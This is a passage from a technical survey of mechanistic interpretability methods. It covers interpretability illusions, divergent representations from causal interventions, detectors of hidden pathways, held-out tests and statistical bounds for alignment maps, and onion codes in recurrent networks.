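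Sutter and colleagues caution that when researchers remove one component from a language model, others can compensate, an effect called self-repair. A small drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that the removed component was unused, and they regard the result as strong evidence but not proof. They could not run this test for the gender rule because the model does not follow that rule.

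A large drop can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites an experiment in which suddenly silencing a brain region stopped zebra finches from singing, although birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. Sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depend on the region's activity, so the immediate effect did not isolate the region's own function. The paper therefore recommends stating what a component is supposed to do and deriving from that which quantities should change and which should not. For the carry, the prediction would be that removing it makes answers exactly ten too low, and only for sums that need a carry, a pattern that overall accuracy cannot show.

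### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The argument about parasite features extends an earlier one about a narrower problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along one direction can activate a normally inactive pathway. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is the sum of these values weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

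Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5. Swapping the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two neurons has the same effect, because it turns the state (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal swap works because the disconnected first neuron differs between the inputs, and the swap uses that difference to change the dormant second neuron, which affects the output.

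Makelov and colleagues proposed testing this by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output, then swapping along what remains. If the effect largely disappears, the original swap depended on the removed part.

They applied the test to GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, using a direction that records which name came first. They used DAS to fit one direction inside the MLP layer of block 8 and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output. The MLP activation has 3,072 numbers, which the output weights reduce to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. The first measure in the table is the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would remove that preference.

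| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, but the MLP direction lost most of it. Earlier research had also found that this MLP layer contributed little to the task.

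*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objected that the test also rejects directions that both sides consider genuine. In the copying network, the third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its component (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

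This figure depends on a choice of scale. If we rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as in an ordinary swap along a direction, the full effect returns. But it also returns for the illusory diagonal, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron keeps. So in this network, the test cannot favour the genuine direction on either scale. The test has a better chance of distinguishing directions in an MLP layer with 768 outputs.

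Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a faithful direction can overlap with dimensions the next layer ignores, because the directions in which hidden states vary across real inputs need not avoid those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are arbitrary in the copying network, because rotating its hidden layer can give the illusory direction the role of the third neuron. They argue that a real transformer is different, since such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

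The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find the variable, given that the model answers 91.6% of the problems correctly. They note that lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three with an effect this large would together reliably change it.

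Copying one direction of the MLP activation from the source pushed the model towards the source's answer, but copying the whole activation did not. This is the most informative comparison for judging whether later layers use the variable. The MLP could hold two signals about name position that normally cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation. Even then, the MLP activation as a whole would not normally supply the name position to later layers.

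Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite feature can read a direction that the network uses for some other purpose, so removing the dimensions the network ignores may not reveal it. Its steering direction can also be active on real inputs. In the gender example, a plural subject such as "the women" might produce a state close to (1, 2).

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

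A divergent representation is a hidden state that an intervention creates but real inputs do not produce. Ordinary swaps can easily create one. For example, if all natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swaps can create divergent states when the natural states fill almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The paper also found divergence in language models under several common kinds of intervention, including DAS.

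Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later computation. The paper defines a function's behavioural null-space as the set of changes that can be added to any of the states under study without changing the function's result. A change that is harmless to a claim about the final output can still be harmful to a claim about an intermediate layer, because it may have an effect there.

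An intervention is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant real inputs, and that pathway influences the output. The paper illustrates this with a layer of three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each class B state.

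| State | Outputs of the three units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First class A input | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A input | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class B input | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First class B input after the intervention | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input after the intervention | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both class B inputs move to class A, so the intervention appears to succeed. But for the first input, the score comes entirely from the third unit, which never contributes on a real input.

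Such a change can also affect the predicted class only in some contexts. The paper adds a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. When the context value is 0.9, no natural state in the example gives class C, but the first altered state does, because its third unit also adds to the score for C. A researcher who tested only lower context values would have seen the expected class A and missed the side effect.

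### The counterfactual latent loss

One response is to train the map to keep swapped states close to natural ones. For each swap, the algorithm specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. The researcher finds real inputs with those values and averages their hidden states. This average is the counterfactual latent vector, c. If ĥ is the state after the swap, the counterfactual latent loss is

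½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c),

where the first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The researcher multiplies this loss by an adjustable weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss, which rewards the correct output.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* tested this on a seven-billion-parameter language model with Boundless DAS. Small weights reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. The paper also tried a version that acts only on the coordinates assigned to variables and replaces the output loss altogether. On synthetic data with ten classes, the results were:

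| Training loss | Divergence along the variables | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Output loss only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

Divergence here is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. The new loss cut divergence by more than three quarters while IIA stayed almost the same. When the researchers fitted maps to some classes and applied them to others, lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy.

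The loss would expose the false gender claim in the worked example. After a swap from masculine to feminine, c is the average state of feminine subjects, (1, −1), whereas the parasite map produces (1, 2). A map trained to produce (1, −1) leaves the verb singular, so the output contradicts the claim. This works because the dataset contains only singular subjects. Including natural feminine plurals would move the average towards the plural region.

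Other variables may have no natural examples to average. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 would require ones digits that add to 11 without producing a carry, which no real problem has. A natural counterpart exists only if the layer has already reduced the ones digits to the final digit 1. The authors also warn that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and their loss does not distinguish harmless from pernicious changes.

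### Scoring detectors against planted pathways

Detectors of pernicious divergence are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which successful swaps in a real model used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway unit had a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced. The units therefore stayed inactive on those prompts and left the model's behaviour unchanged, but an intervention could activate them.

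The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" for a subject and "he" or "she" for a person. After each successful intervention, the researchers switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran this test on about 1.4 million interventions, including many kinds besides DAS.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The most obvious detectors measure how far the swapped state lies from natural states. Two common versions scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task in every model, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. States that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than those that used the model's own mechanism. A plausible reason is that a small shift in the state can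 change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger shift.

Liu and Chen proposed looking at the later layers instead. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, works in four steps:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on real prompts that lead to each answer.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin over the alternative.
3. Run it again, but force every later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer.
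4. Divide the lost margin by the margin on a typical real prompt.

A value near zero means the answer persists without unusual activity. The measure was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. But the measure is designed to detect this property, so Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check.

In the harder case, the pathway spans 128 neurons that each stay within their natural range, so only their combination is unusual. The measure fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 on most of the larger models' tasks, but 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5 7B. No detector in the study works reliably on such pathways.

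The experiment also shows that DAS can rely on a hidden pathway when one is available. On the pronoun task, with planted pathways that push individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of successful DAS swaps got most of their effect from those pathways. DAS optimises only the output, so nothing in its objective favours the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

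The penalty worked less well when the researchers kept DAS away from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on the pronoun task still depended on the planted pathways. A researcher who searches in the wrong place can therefore find a false variable even with the penalty.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. To test how well this criterion detects successes that use the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen applied it to such successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of those that used out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that use out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence against those that use unusual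 combinations.

In unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, when the researchers excluded the strongest directions from the search, about 30% of the successful swaps on verb agreement relied on out-of-range activity. They suspected that these swaps used the wrong mechanism but could not confirm it, because the model had no planted pathway to switch off. Self-repair also complicates this measure, because later layers may react to the forced values.

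### What each test establishes

The tests support different claims about a variable, and a false claim can pass one while failing another.

| Test | What a pass supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | The map can control the output | The control may come from a parasite feature or hidden pathway |
| Swapped states close to natural ones | The swap avoids obviously unusual states | A small change may activate a hidden pathway |
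| Forcing later neurons into natural ranges | The answer does not need out-of-range neurons | The variable may not normally cause that activity |
| Ablation | The network needs something in the removed part | The removal may have disturbed another computation |

The third test would probably miss the gender parasite, because once the map has moved s to 2, the later layers can respond just as they do to a real plural subject. Their activity is natural, even though gender does not cause it on real inputs. Ablating gender, by contrast, would leave the network's verbs unchanged.

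These tests are still needed when the map is restricted to linear functions. The parasite features, the illusory direction in GPT-2 and the successes through planted pathways all came from linear maps, many of them rotations. Linearity limits how a map can connect a variable to the output, but a linear map can still make a connection that the network itself does not.

Even ablation cannot distinguish the two claims in the two-bit example from the first section. In the AND network, setting *a* XOR *b* to 0 makes the network output *b*, which is wrong for one of the four inputs. Setting *a* to 1 has the same effect. Checks for unnatural activity cannot distinguish the claims either, because the swaps for both claims produce only natural states.

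Standard ablation removes a linear subspace, which makes its results harder to interpret when the code is nonlinear. In the previous section's example, a layer stores a variable as the product of two signs, p and q. Removing p destroys both p and the product, so a drop in accuracy does not show which one the later layers need. A more precise test replaces one natural state with another in which one or both signs are flipped. If flipping either sign alone changes the output but flipping both does not, the output depends on the product and not on the individual signs. This test requires no linear subspace or fitted inverse, but the researcher must already know the code and find real inputs that differ only in these signs.

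## Requiring the map to work on held-out inputs

Researchers can also judge an alignment map by its score on inputs not used to fit it. This test does not restrict the map's form, so a nonlinear map is as acceptable as a rotation if it locates the variable in hidden states from those held-out inputs.

In the AND network, such a test can expose a false claim. The output layer adds two neurons and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 1.8. Suppose we claim that the layer holds v = a XOR b and that the network outputs b AND NOT v, and we fit a map without using the input (1, 1). An invertible linear map can use r = 0.3a + 1.3b as a stand-in for v and write along a direction where raising r by 1 lowers the total by 1. After a swap, the total is the base's total plus the base's r minus the source's r.

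| Input (a, b) | a XOR b | r | Total without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.60 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 1.28 |
| (1, 1), left out of the fitting | 0 | 1.6 | 1.88 |

All nine swaps among the first three inputs match the false algorithm. With (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, for example, the total becomes 0.60 + 1.3 − 0 = 1.90, so the network outputs 1, as predicted. Of the seven pairs that involve (1, 1), only four match. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm again predicts 1, but the total is 0.60 + 1.3 − 1.6 = 0.30. The 20-degree turn that recovers *a* gives the right output on all 16 pairs.

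### Kinds of held-out test

The value of a held-out test depends on how its inputs differ from those used to fit the map. A thousand sentences give a million base–source pairs. If a researcher sets aside a random tenth of those pairs for testing, each sentence still appears in about 1,800 of the pairs used for fitting, so a map that memorised the right value for each sentence could pass. Testing on new sentences prevents this, but those sentences may still contain names that appeared in the fitting data.

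The table gives examples for indirect object identification, where "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Anna".

| What is new in the test | Example | How a false claim could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs or sentences | Anna and Ben find a key | The map has memorised the names |
| Values | Names that never occur in the fitting data | The map relies on the wording of one template |
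| Template | "After lunch with Anna, Ben passed the salt to" | The map relies on something that usually accompanies the variable |
| Task variant | Companies that sell each other goods | The same, if the two still go together |

The last two rows concern correlations in the data, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. Suppose a network receives two numbers, stores the first in a hidden neuron and copies that neuron to the output. If the two numbers are equal in all the available data, the false claim that the neuron holds the second number passes every swap, including swaps with numbers that never occurred during fitting. The claim fails only on inputs where the two numbers differ.

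### Unseen names

When Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on untrained language models, the test sentences were new but reused names from the fitting data. In a further experiment on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they used one set of names for fitting and a completely different set for testing. They tried orthogonal maps and reversible networks of width 64, again at the middle layer.

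| Map | Untrained model, unseen names | Trained model, unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | No alignment | "Reasonably high" IIA |
| Reversible network | No alignment | Perfect IIA |

The paper's discussion section mentions that maps failed on new names, but not that this happened only with the untrained model. The difference between the two models is more informative than the failure itself. Even with nonlinear maps allowed, testing on unseen names revealed this difference, which had been hidden when the maps were fitted and tested on the same names.

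A plausible explanation is that an untrained model gives each name an unrelated random vector. The map itself then has to learn each name separately, and what it learns about "Anna" helps little with a name it wasn't fitted to. A trained model probably processes all names in much the same way, so a map fitted to some of them also works for others.

New values do not always have this effect. Objects in the hierarchical equality task are lists of random numbers, so practically every object in the test data is new, yet the most complex maps still exceeded 80% IIA on an untrained network. The new objects came from the same range of numbers as the objects used for fitting, so the map could probably interpolate between those, whereas an unseen name need not lie between familiar ones. The result for names is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one size of model, so it does not yet establish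 a general rule.

Even a perfect score on unseen names does not show whether the trained model represents the giver's position or the name it is about to output. A map could generalise in either case, as long as the model represents that information in the same way for every name.

### The triviality arguments and Chalmers's reply

The demand that a map work on new inputs also has a philosophical defence. Geiger, Harding and Icard develop it from an old debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam gave an early answer in 1967, which was that the system's physical states must map to the computation's states so that changes in the system mirror the steps of the computation.

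Putnam himself later argued, as did John Searle, that such a condition is far too easy to meet. For example, suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warms in the sun from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we map 10 and 12 degrees to A and the other two temperatures to B, the rock has gone through A, B, A and B. We could make a similar map for any other program. This works because each state has no parts and the map has to cover only what actually happened.

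David Chalmers replied in 1996 by describing computations as combinatorial state automata, machines whose state is a list of separate values. To implement such a machine, a system must have a separate part for each value, and the parts must affect one another as the values do. The rock's temperature is one number, so nothing in this mapping corresponds to changing one value while the others stay the same.

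The triviality theorem refutes this reply too, because someone using an unrestricted map can choose the parts so that they have the required causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the resulting changes are modular, meaning that someone can set one variable without disturbing another and can set two variables in either order.

### Two other ways to exclude contrived maps

One response is to accept only maps with natural coordinates. A theory of naturalness might exclude the theorem's map, whose coordinates are bizarre combinations of neurons. But the theory would have to explain why a rotation of the neurons is natural and the XOR map is not, even though the XOR map would be right for some networks.

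The other response is to decide what a state represents independently of its role in the proposed algorithm. If a hidden state does not represent "these two objects are the same", the network cannot be running an algorithm that uses this judgement, however well the swaps work. An independent theory of representation could exclude many maps, but someone has to supply and defend it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard object that both responses need a basis outside the usual account of causal explanation. On that account, we explain a system by learning how to control it and how it would behave if things were different. The theorem's map gives perfect control and correctly predicts the system's behavior under every change the algorithm covers, so a critic who still rejects the map must require something else from an explanation.

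They also describe a difficulty with deriving representation from causal role alone. Suppose a network compares objects correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We would like to say that the network misrepresents this pair. But an algorithm that includes the exception matches the network better than the plain algorithm does, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake. We can call the exception an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its lower accuracy, so the highest IIA is not always the best guide to what a network represents. The plain algorithm also gives an answer for untested objects, where a list of known exceptions cannot be used to predict new ones.

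### Moving the demand from implementation to explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore keep a permissive definition of implementation, under which any map that makes the interventions match is enough. They compare the theorem to older results, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Theorists often welcome such results because they guarantee that successful behaviour comes with a matching internal structure, but these results also place no restriction on the mapping between the two.

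The stricter requirement applies to explanation. They think matching interventions would be nearly all we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, in one system at one moment. In practice, we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, and we may also want to know what it will do after further training. A task usually extends well beyond the examples anyone has listed.

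Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces show the same expression, and whether these two answers agree. If we explain this by the algorithm with two equality judgements, we should expect the child to manage a new version in which arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A child who fails has not mastered the general algorithm, and the state we labelled "same" meant at most "same expression". Similarly, a good map for a network brings new inputs under the same algorithm. They expect a map to do this when it follows the network's own way of encoding things, and suggest that linear maps may be useful partly for this reason. The right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

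Taking this position means accepting the theorem's main point, because the bare claim that a network implements an algorithm is then almost uninformative about the network. The remaining question is which of the many true claims of this kind are useful. Separating the two issues is reasonable, but it answers the triviality result only if the test of usefulness can distinguish good maps from contrived ones.

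The theorem's map covers every possible input, so requiring only that a map work on unseen inputs would not exclude it. But nobody could obtain this map from a sample, because building it requires knowing in advance which hidden state each input produces. Aaronson's proposal would exclude the map because of the computation it performs, whereas a held-out test excludes it because a researcher could not have fitted it beforehand. The test therefore works only if the researcher fixes the map before using the new inputs, and its result depends on the fitting procedure and the data as well as on the map.

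Predicting ordinary outputs is not enough either. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so an algorithm that also solves it will predict the network's answers to new inputs with any map or none. A map is useful for prediction only when it helps forecast something less obvious, such as the result of a new swap or which inputs the network will get wrong.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

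*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether variables that earlier research had located in language models can predict which of a model's answers will be correct.

The five tasks ranged from rule-based problems to general knowledge. They were indirect object identification, recall of facts about entities, multiple-choice exam questions, a test of whether a model had unlearned material about Harry Potter, and PriceTag, in which the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. For each task, the researchers collected ordinary examples and several shifted sets. Some shifts changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Others changed the values, for example by using names from another language. The models made more mistakes on the shifted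 sets, even though the correct rule stayed the same.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, applies interchange interventions to one new input at a time:

1. Use DAS with a rotation to locate a variable on ordinary examples that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new input and record its answer, without checking whether it is right.
3. Copy the variable from the new input into several ordinary inputs with known answers.
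4. Measure how strongly the model now gives the answer it gave to the new input.

If copying the variable reliably transfers the answer too, the answer probably came from the mechanism that works on ordinary examples, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. If the answer does not transfer, it may have come from somewhere else. A second method, value probing, trains a classifier to recognise the variable's possible values and predicts a likely error when an input is close to the boundary between two values.

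Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes on internal states chosen without regard to their causal role. They used AUROC to score how well each method ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The causal methods did about as well as confidence scores or slightly better on ordinary examples, and significantly better than existing methods on the shifted sets. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

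Geiger, Harding and Icard ask for this kind of evidence, and they cite this experiment. A map fitted on ordinary prompts helped to predict failures on prompts of a different kind. An algorithm that always gives the right answer could not predict those failures. But all the maps were rotations, and the variables came from algorithms that other researchers had already supported. The experiment therefore shows that good linear maps can predict errors, but it doesn't test whether bad maps can too. A direct test would fit a variable known to be false, or a flexible nonlinear map, and compare its predictions with those of the accepted variable.

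The method can also be wrong about a model that has more than one way to solve a task. If an unfamiliar prompt triggers a different mechanism that also works, the answer will not depend on the variable, and the method will predict an error that does not occur.

### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An average score can hide a variable that works perfectly for some inputs and not at all for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to find the two groups:

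1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count against the map.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example by DAS.
3. Swap the variable between every two inputs in both directions, and link them if both swaps match the algorithm.
4. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. The search starts from the best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time.
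5. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to this group, which they call a bucket.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate (p AND q) OR s, where p, q and s are comparisons between symbols in the prompt. The proposed algorithm was deliberately crude, with the final answer as its only variable. DAS found a place in the model where this variable had an IIA of about 78%. The buckets showed that the model held s at that place, not the final answer. In one bucket, p AND q was always false, so the final answer was s, and in the other, p AND q was always true.

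A short calculation supports this diagnosis, assuming p, q and s are independent and each is true half the time. When s is true in the source, copying it gives the predicted answer, "true". When s is false in the source, the swap gives the predicted answer only if p AND q has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is 50% + (50% × 62.5%), or about 81%. The reported 78% for the wrong variable is close to what we should expect from a perfect encoding of s.

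Li and colleagues then treated p AND q as a new variable and repeated the procedure, which separated p from q. They concluded that the model computes (p AND q) OR s rather than the equivalent formula (p OR s) AND (q OR s).

The second experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompts listed ten events, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer using the relevant event's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The main bucket mostly contained questions about the first three events and the last one, while questions about the middle of the list fell outside it.

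Classifiers extended this division to new prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90% on the prompts selected by a rule based on position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used features of the model's internal activity. A researcher who chooses inputs after seeing which swaps succeed can always find a few that fit. The held-out test shows that the inputs where swaps succeed can be predicted in advance, so the limited claim about position is not just a result of choosing inputs that fit.

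In the third experiment, on the languages spoken in different cities, a high score within a bucket means much less. The researchers trained a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B to control the language the model associates with a city without changing other facts, such as the city's time zone. Its IIA on held-out examples was only 14.3%. The procedure found one bucket of mainly English-speaking cities and another of mainly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would score perfectly on such swaps. Only swaps between different languages would test the variable, and these mostly failed. A bucket supports a claim only if the variable takes different values within it, as position does in the second experiment.

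Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method must start from a task and a candidate alignment, and that most of their hypotheses had a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors could accumulate until no large bucket remains.

### Bounding the error from a finite sample

A held-out score is computed from a limited number of swaps, so it only estimates the true average over all relevant inputs and interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) bounds how far the estimate may be from that average. The researcher first has to define the average by stating which inputs the claim covers and how often each kind of intervention occurs.

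If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured score is within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This formula's guarantee does not hold if a researcher watches the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore also uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every stopping point. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points. In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler makes a series of bets against each possible value of the true average. If the bets against a value multiply the gambler's money by twenty, that value is excluded at 95% confidence.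 When nearly every swap succeeds, this method excludes low values quickly.

One experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits and a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. Each intervention swapped a random selection of the units between two images. Fidelity was the share of interventions after which the two networks agreed.

| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated fidelity | Tests needed to certify 90%, simple method | Tests needed, betting method |
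|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| 50% | 68.9% | Not certified | Not certified |

The same simplification can look excellent or poor depending on how many units the interventions change, so a certificate means little unless it specifies which interventions it covers.

Trying many maps and reporting the best one also requires a correction. A researcher who fits maps at ten layers from ten random starts has 100 chances of a lucky score. Dividing δ by 100 keeps the overall error rate at 5% but widens the margin for 1,000 fixed swaps from 4.3 to 6.4 points. Asiaee's method lets a researcher test interventions that are likely to fail more often, as long as the final average gives them correspondingly less weight. This helps find counterexamples but can slow certification: in the first row of the table, it raised the number of tests under the betting method from 64 to 131.

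The bounds apply only to the stated population. If a researcher draws 18,400 swaps from sentences that contain the same 20 names, the margin of one point applies only to further swaps with those 20 names. A claim about names in general needs a random sample of names, and the number of different names in the sample limits the claim's precision. Asiaee also notes that the method deals with estimation and cannot establish that an abstraction captures the right causal structure.

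### Why a pass or a failure can mislead

A false variable can generalise to held-out inputs. In the AND network, a nonlinear map that computes a XOR b matches on all 16 pairs, so testing more inputs could not reveal the error, and any certificate would confirm a score of 100%. Sutter and colleagues found that parasite features in language models also scored well on held-out test sets. A held-out test can detect a map that has memorised its data, but it can miss a false connection, which may rest on regularities that hold throughout the network. Detecting such a connection requires testing whether later layers rely on the variable.

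A genuine variable can also fail on held-out inputs, because a network may use it only for some inputs. Gemma seems to use an event's position for events near the start or end of the list, and something else for those in the middle. Requiring success on every question would therefore reject a mechanism that works reliably where the model uses it. Researchers can avoid this by stating which inputs their claim covers. But narrowing that range after each failure can make almost any claim pass, so the narrower claim must be tested on new inputs.

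A map may also fail on held-out inputs because it was fitted to too little data. More swaps do not help if they contain the same few values. This might explain the poor result for languages in Llama, since a subspace fitted to many English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities could have had too few examples of other languages. Li and colleagues instead conclude that the training method merged distinctions between languages to leave other facts unchanged. Refitting the subspace with equal numbers of cities for each language would help decide between these explanations.

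Flexible maps usually need more data than rotations, so too little data could make the test unfair to nonlinear codes even though it permits nonlinear maps. This did not happen with unseen names in the trained Pythia model, where the reversible network scored higher than the orthogonal map. For other variables, a researcher could gradually increase the number of distinct values and plot the held-out score for the trained network and an untrained copy. If the score rises only for the trained network, the earlier failure probably came from too little data.

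The same uncertainty applies to the untrained model's failure on new names. If trained on thousands of names, a large enough map might learn to compare any two name vectors, much as maps learned to compare random objects in the hierarchical equality task. The map would then work on unseen names even in the untrained model, and the test would no longer distinguish that model from the trained one.

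## How the constraints treat known nonlinear codes

A good restriction on alignment maps should still allow maps that can recover a variable a network stores nonlinearly. The best-understood example is the onion code, in which small recurrent networks mark a symbol's position in a sequence by the magnitude of its representation. Language models also place days, months and numbers on circles and other curves, but a linear map may still isolate these variables because a linear subspace can contain a whole curve. In a 2025 competition, nonlinear training methods beat linear DAS on several variables, though nobody had established how the models encode them.

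| Check | Onion code | Circles and other curves | Competition variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity limit | Passes by parameter count, probably fails a limit on computation | Pass with linear maps | No evidence |
| Readability rule | Fails for a one-step reader, passes if the reader receives its own outputs | Pass | No evidence |
| Test of use | Editing a symbol works, no ablation | Pass in some layers, fail in others | Swaps often work, no ablation |
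| Held-out test | Passes on new sequences | Sums pass across tasks | Pass on new examples of the same tasks |

### How an onion code works

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state, using learned gates to control how much each new symbol changes each neuron. After the last symbol, this state has to hold the whole sequence. The network then outputs the symbols one by one and receives each output as its next input.

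A version with two symbols and two neurons shows the idea. Let a be the vector (1, 0) and b the vector (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.25. The sequence a, b, a then gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. To decode it, the network outputs the symbol with the larger coordinate, removes that symbol's contribution and repeats:

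| Step | State | Output | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.25, 0.5) | a | 1 from the first coordinate |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.5) | b | 0.5 from the second coordinate |
| 3 | (0.25, 0) | a | 0.25 from the first coordinate |

This works because each scale is larger than all the later ones combined, so the earliest remaining symbol always has the largest coordinate. Changing the second symbol from b to a moves 0.5 from the second coordinate to the first, which gives (1.75, 0), the state for a, a, a.

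No linear swap can isolate the second position. Suppose the base is a, b, a and the two sources are a, a, a and b, a, b. Both sources have a in the second position, so either swap should produce a, a, a. The sources' states are (1.75, 0) and (0.5, 1.25), and the base's state lies on the straight line between them. On any single coordinate of a linear map, the base's value therefore lies between the sources' values, unless all three are equal. Swapping that coordinate shifts the base in opposite directions for the two sources, or not at all. But the network outputs a, a, a only when the first state coordinate exceeds the second by more than 1.5. The difference is 0.75 in the base, so both swaps would have to increase it, which opposite shifts cannot do. Swapping both coordinates also fails, because it copies the entire source sequence.

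### Evidence that the networks use it

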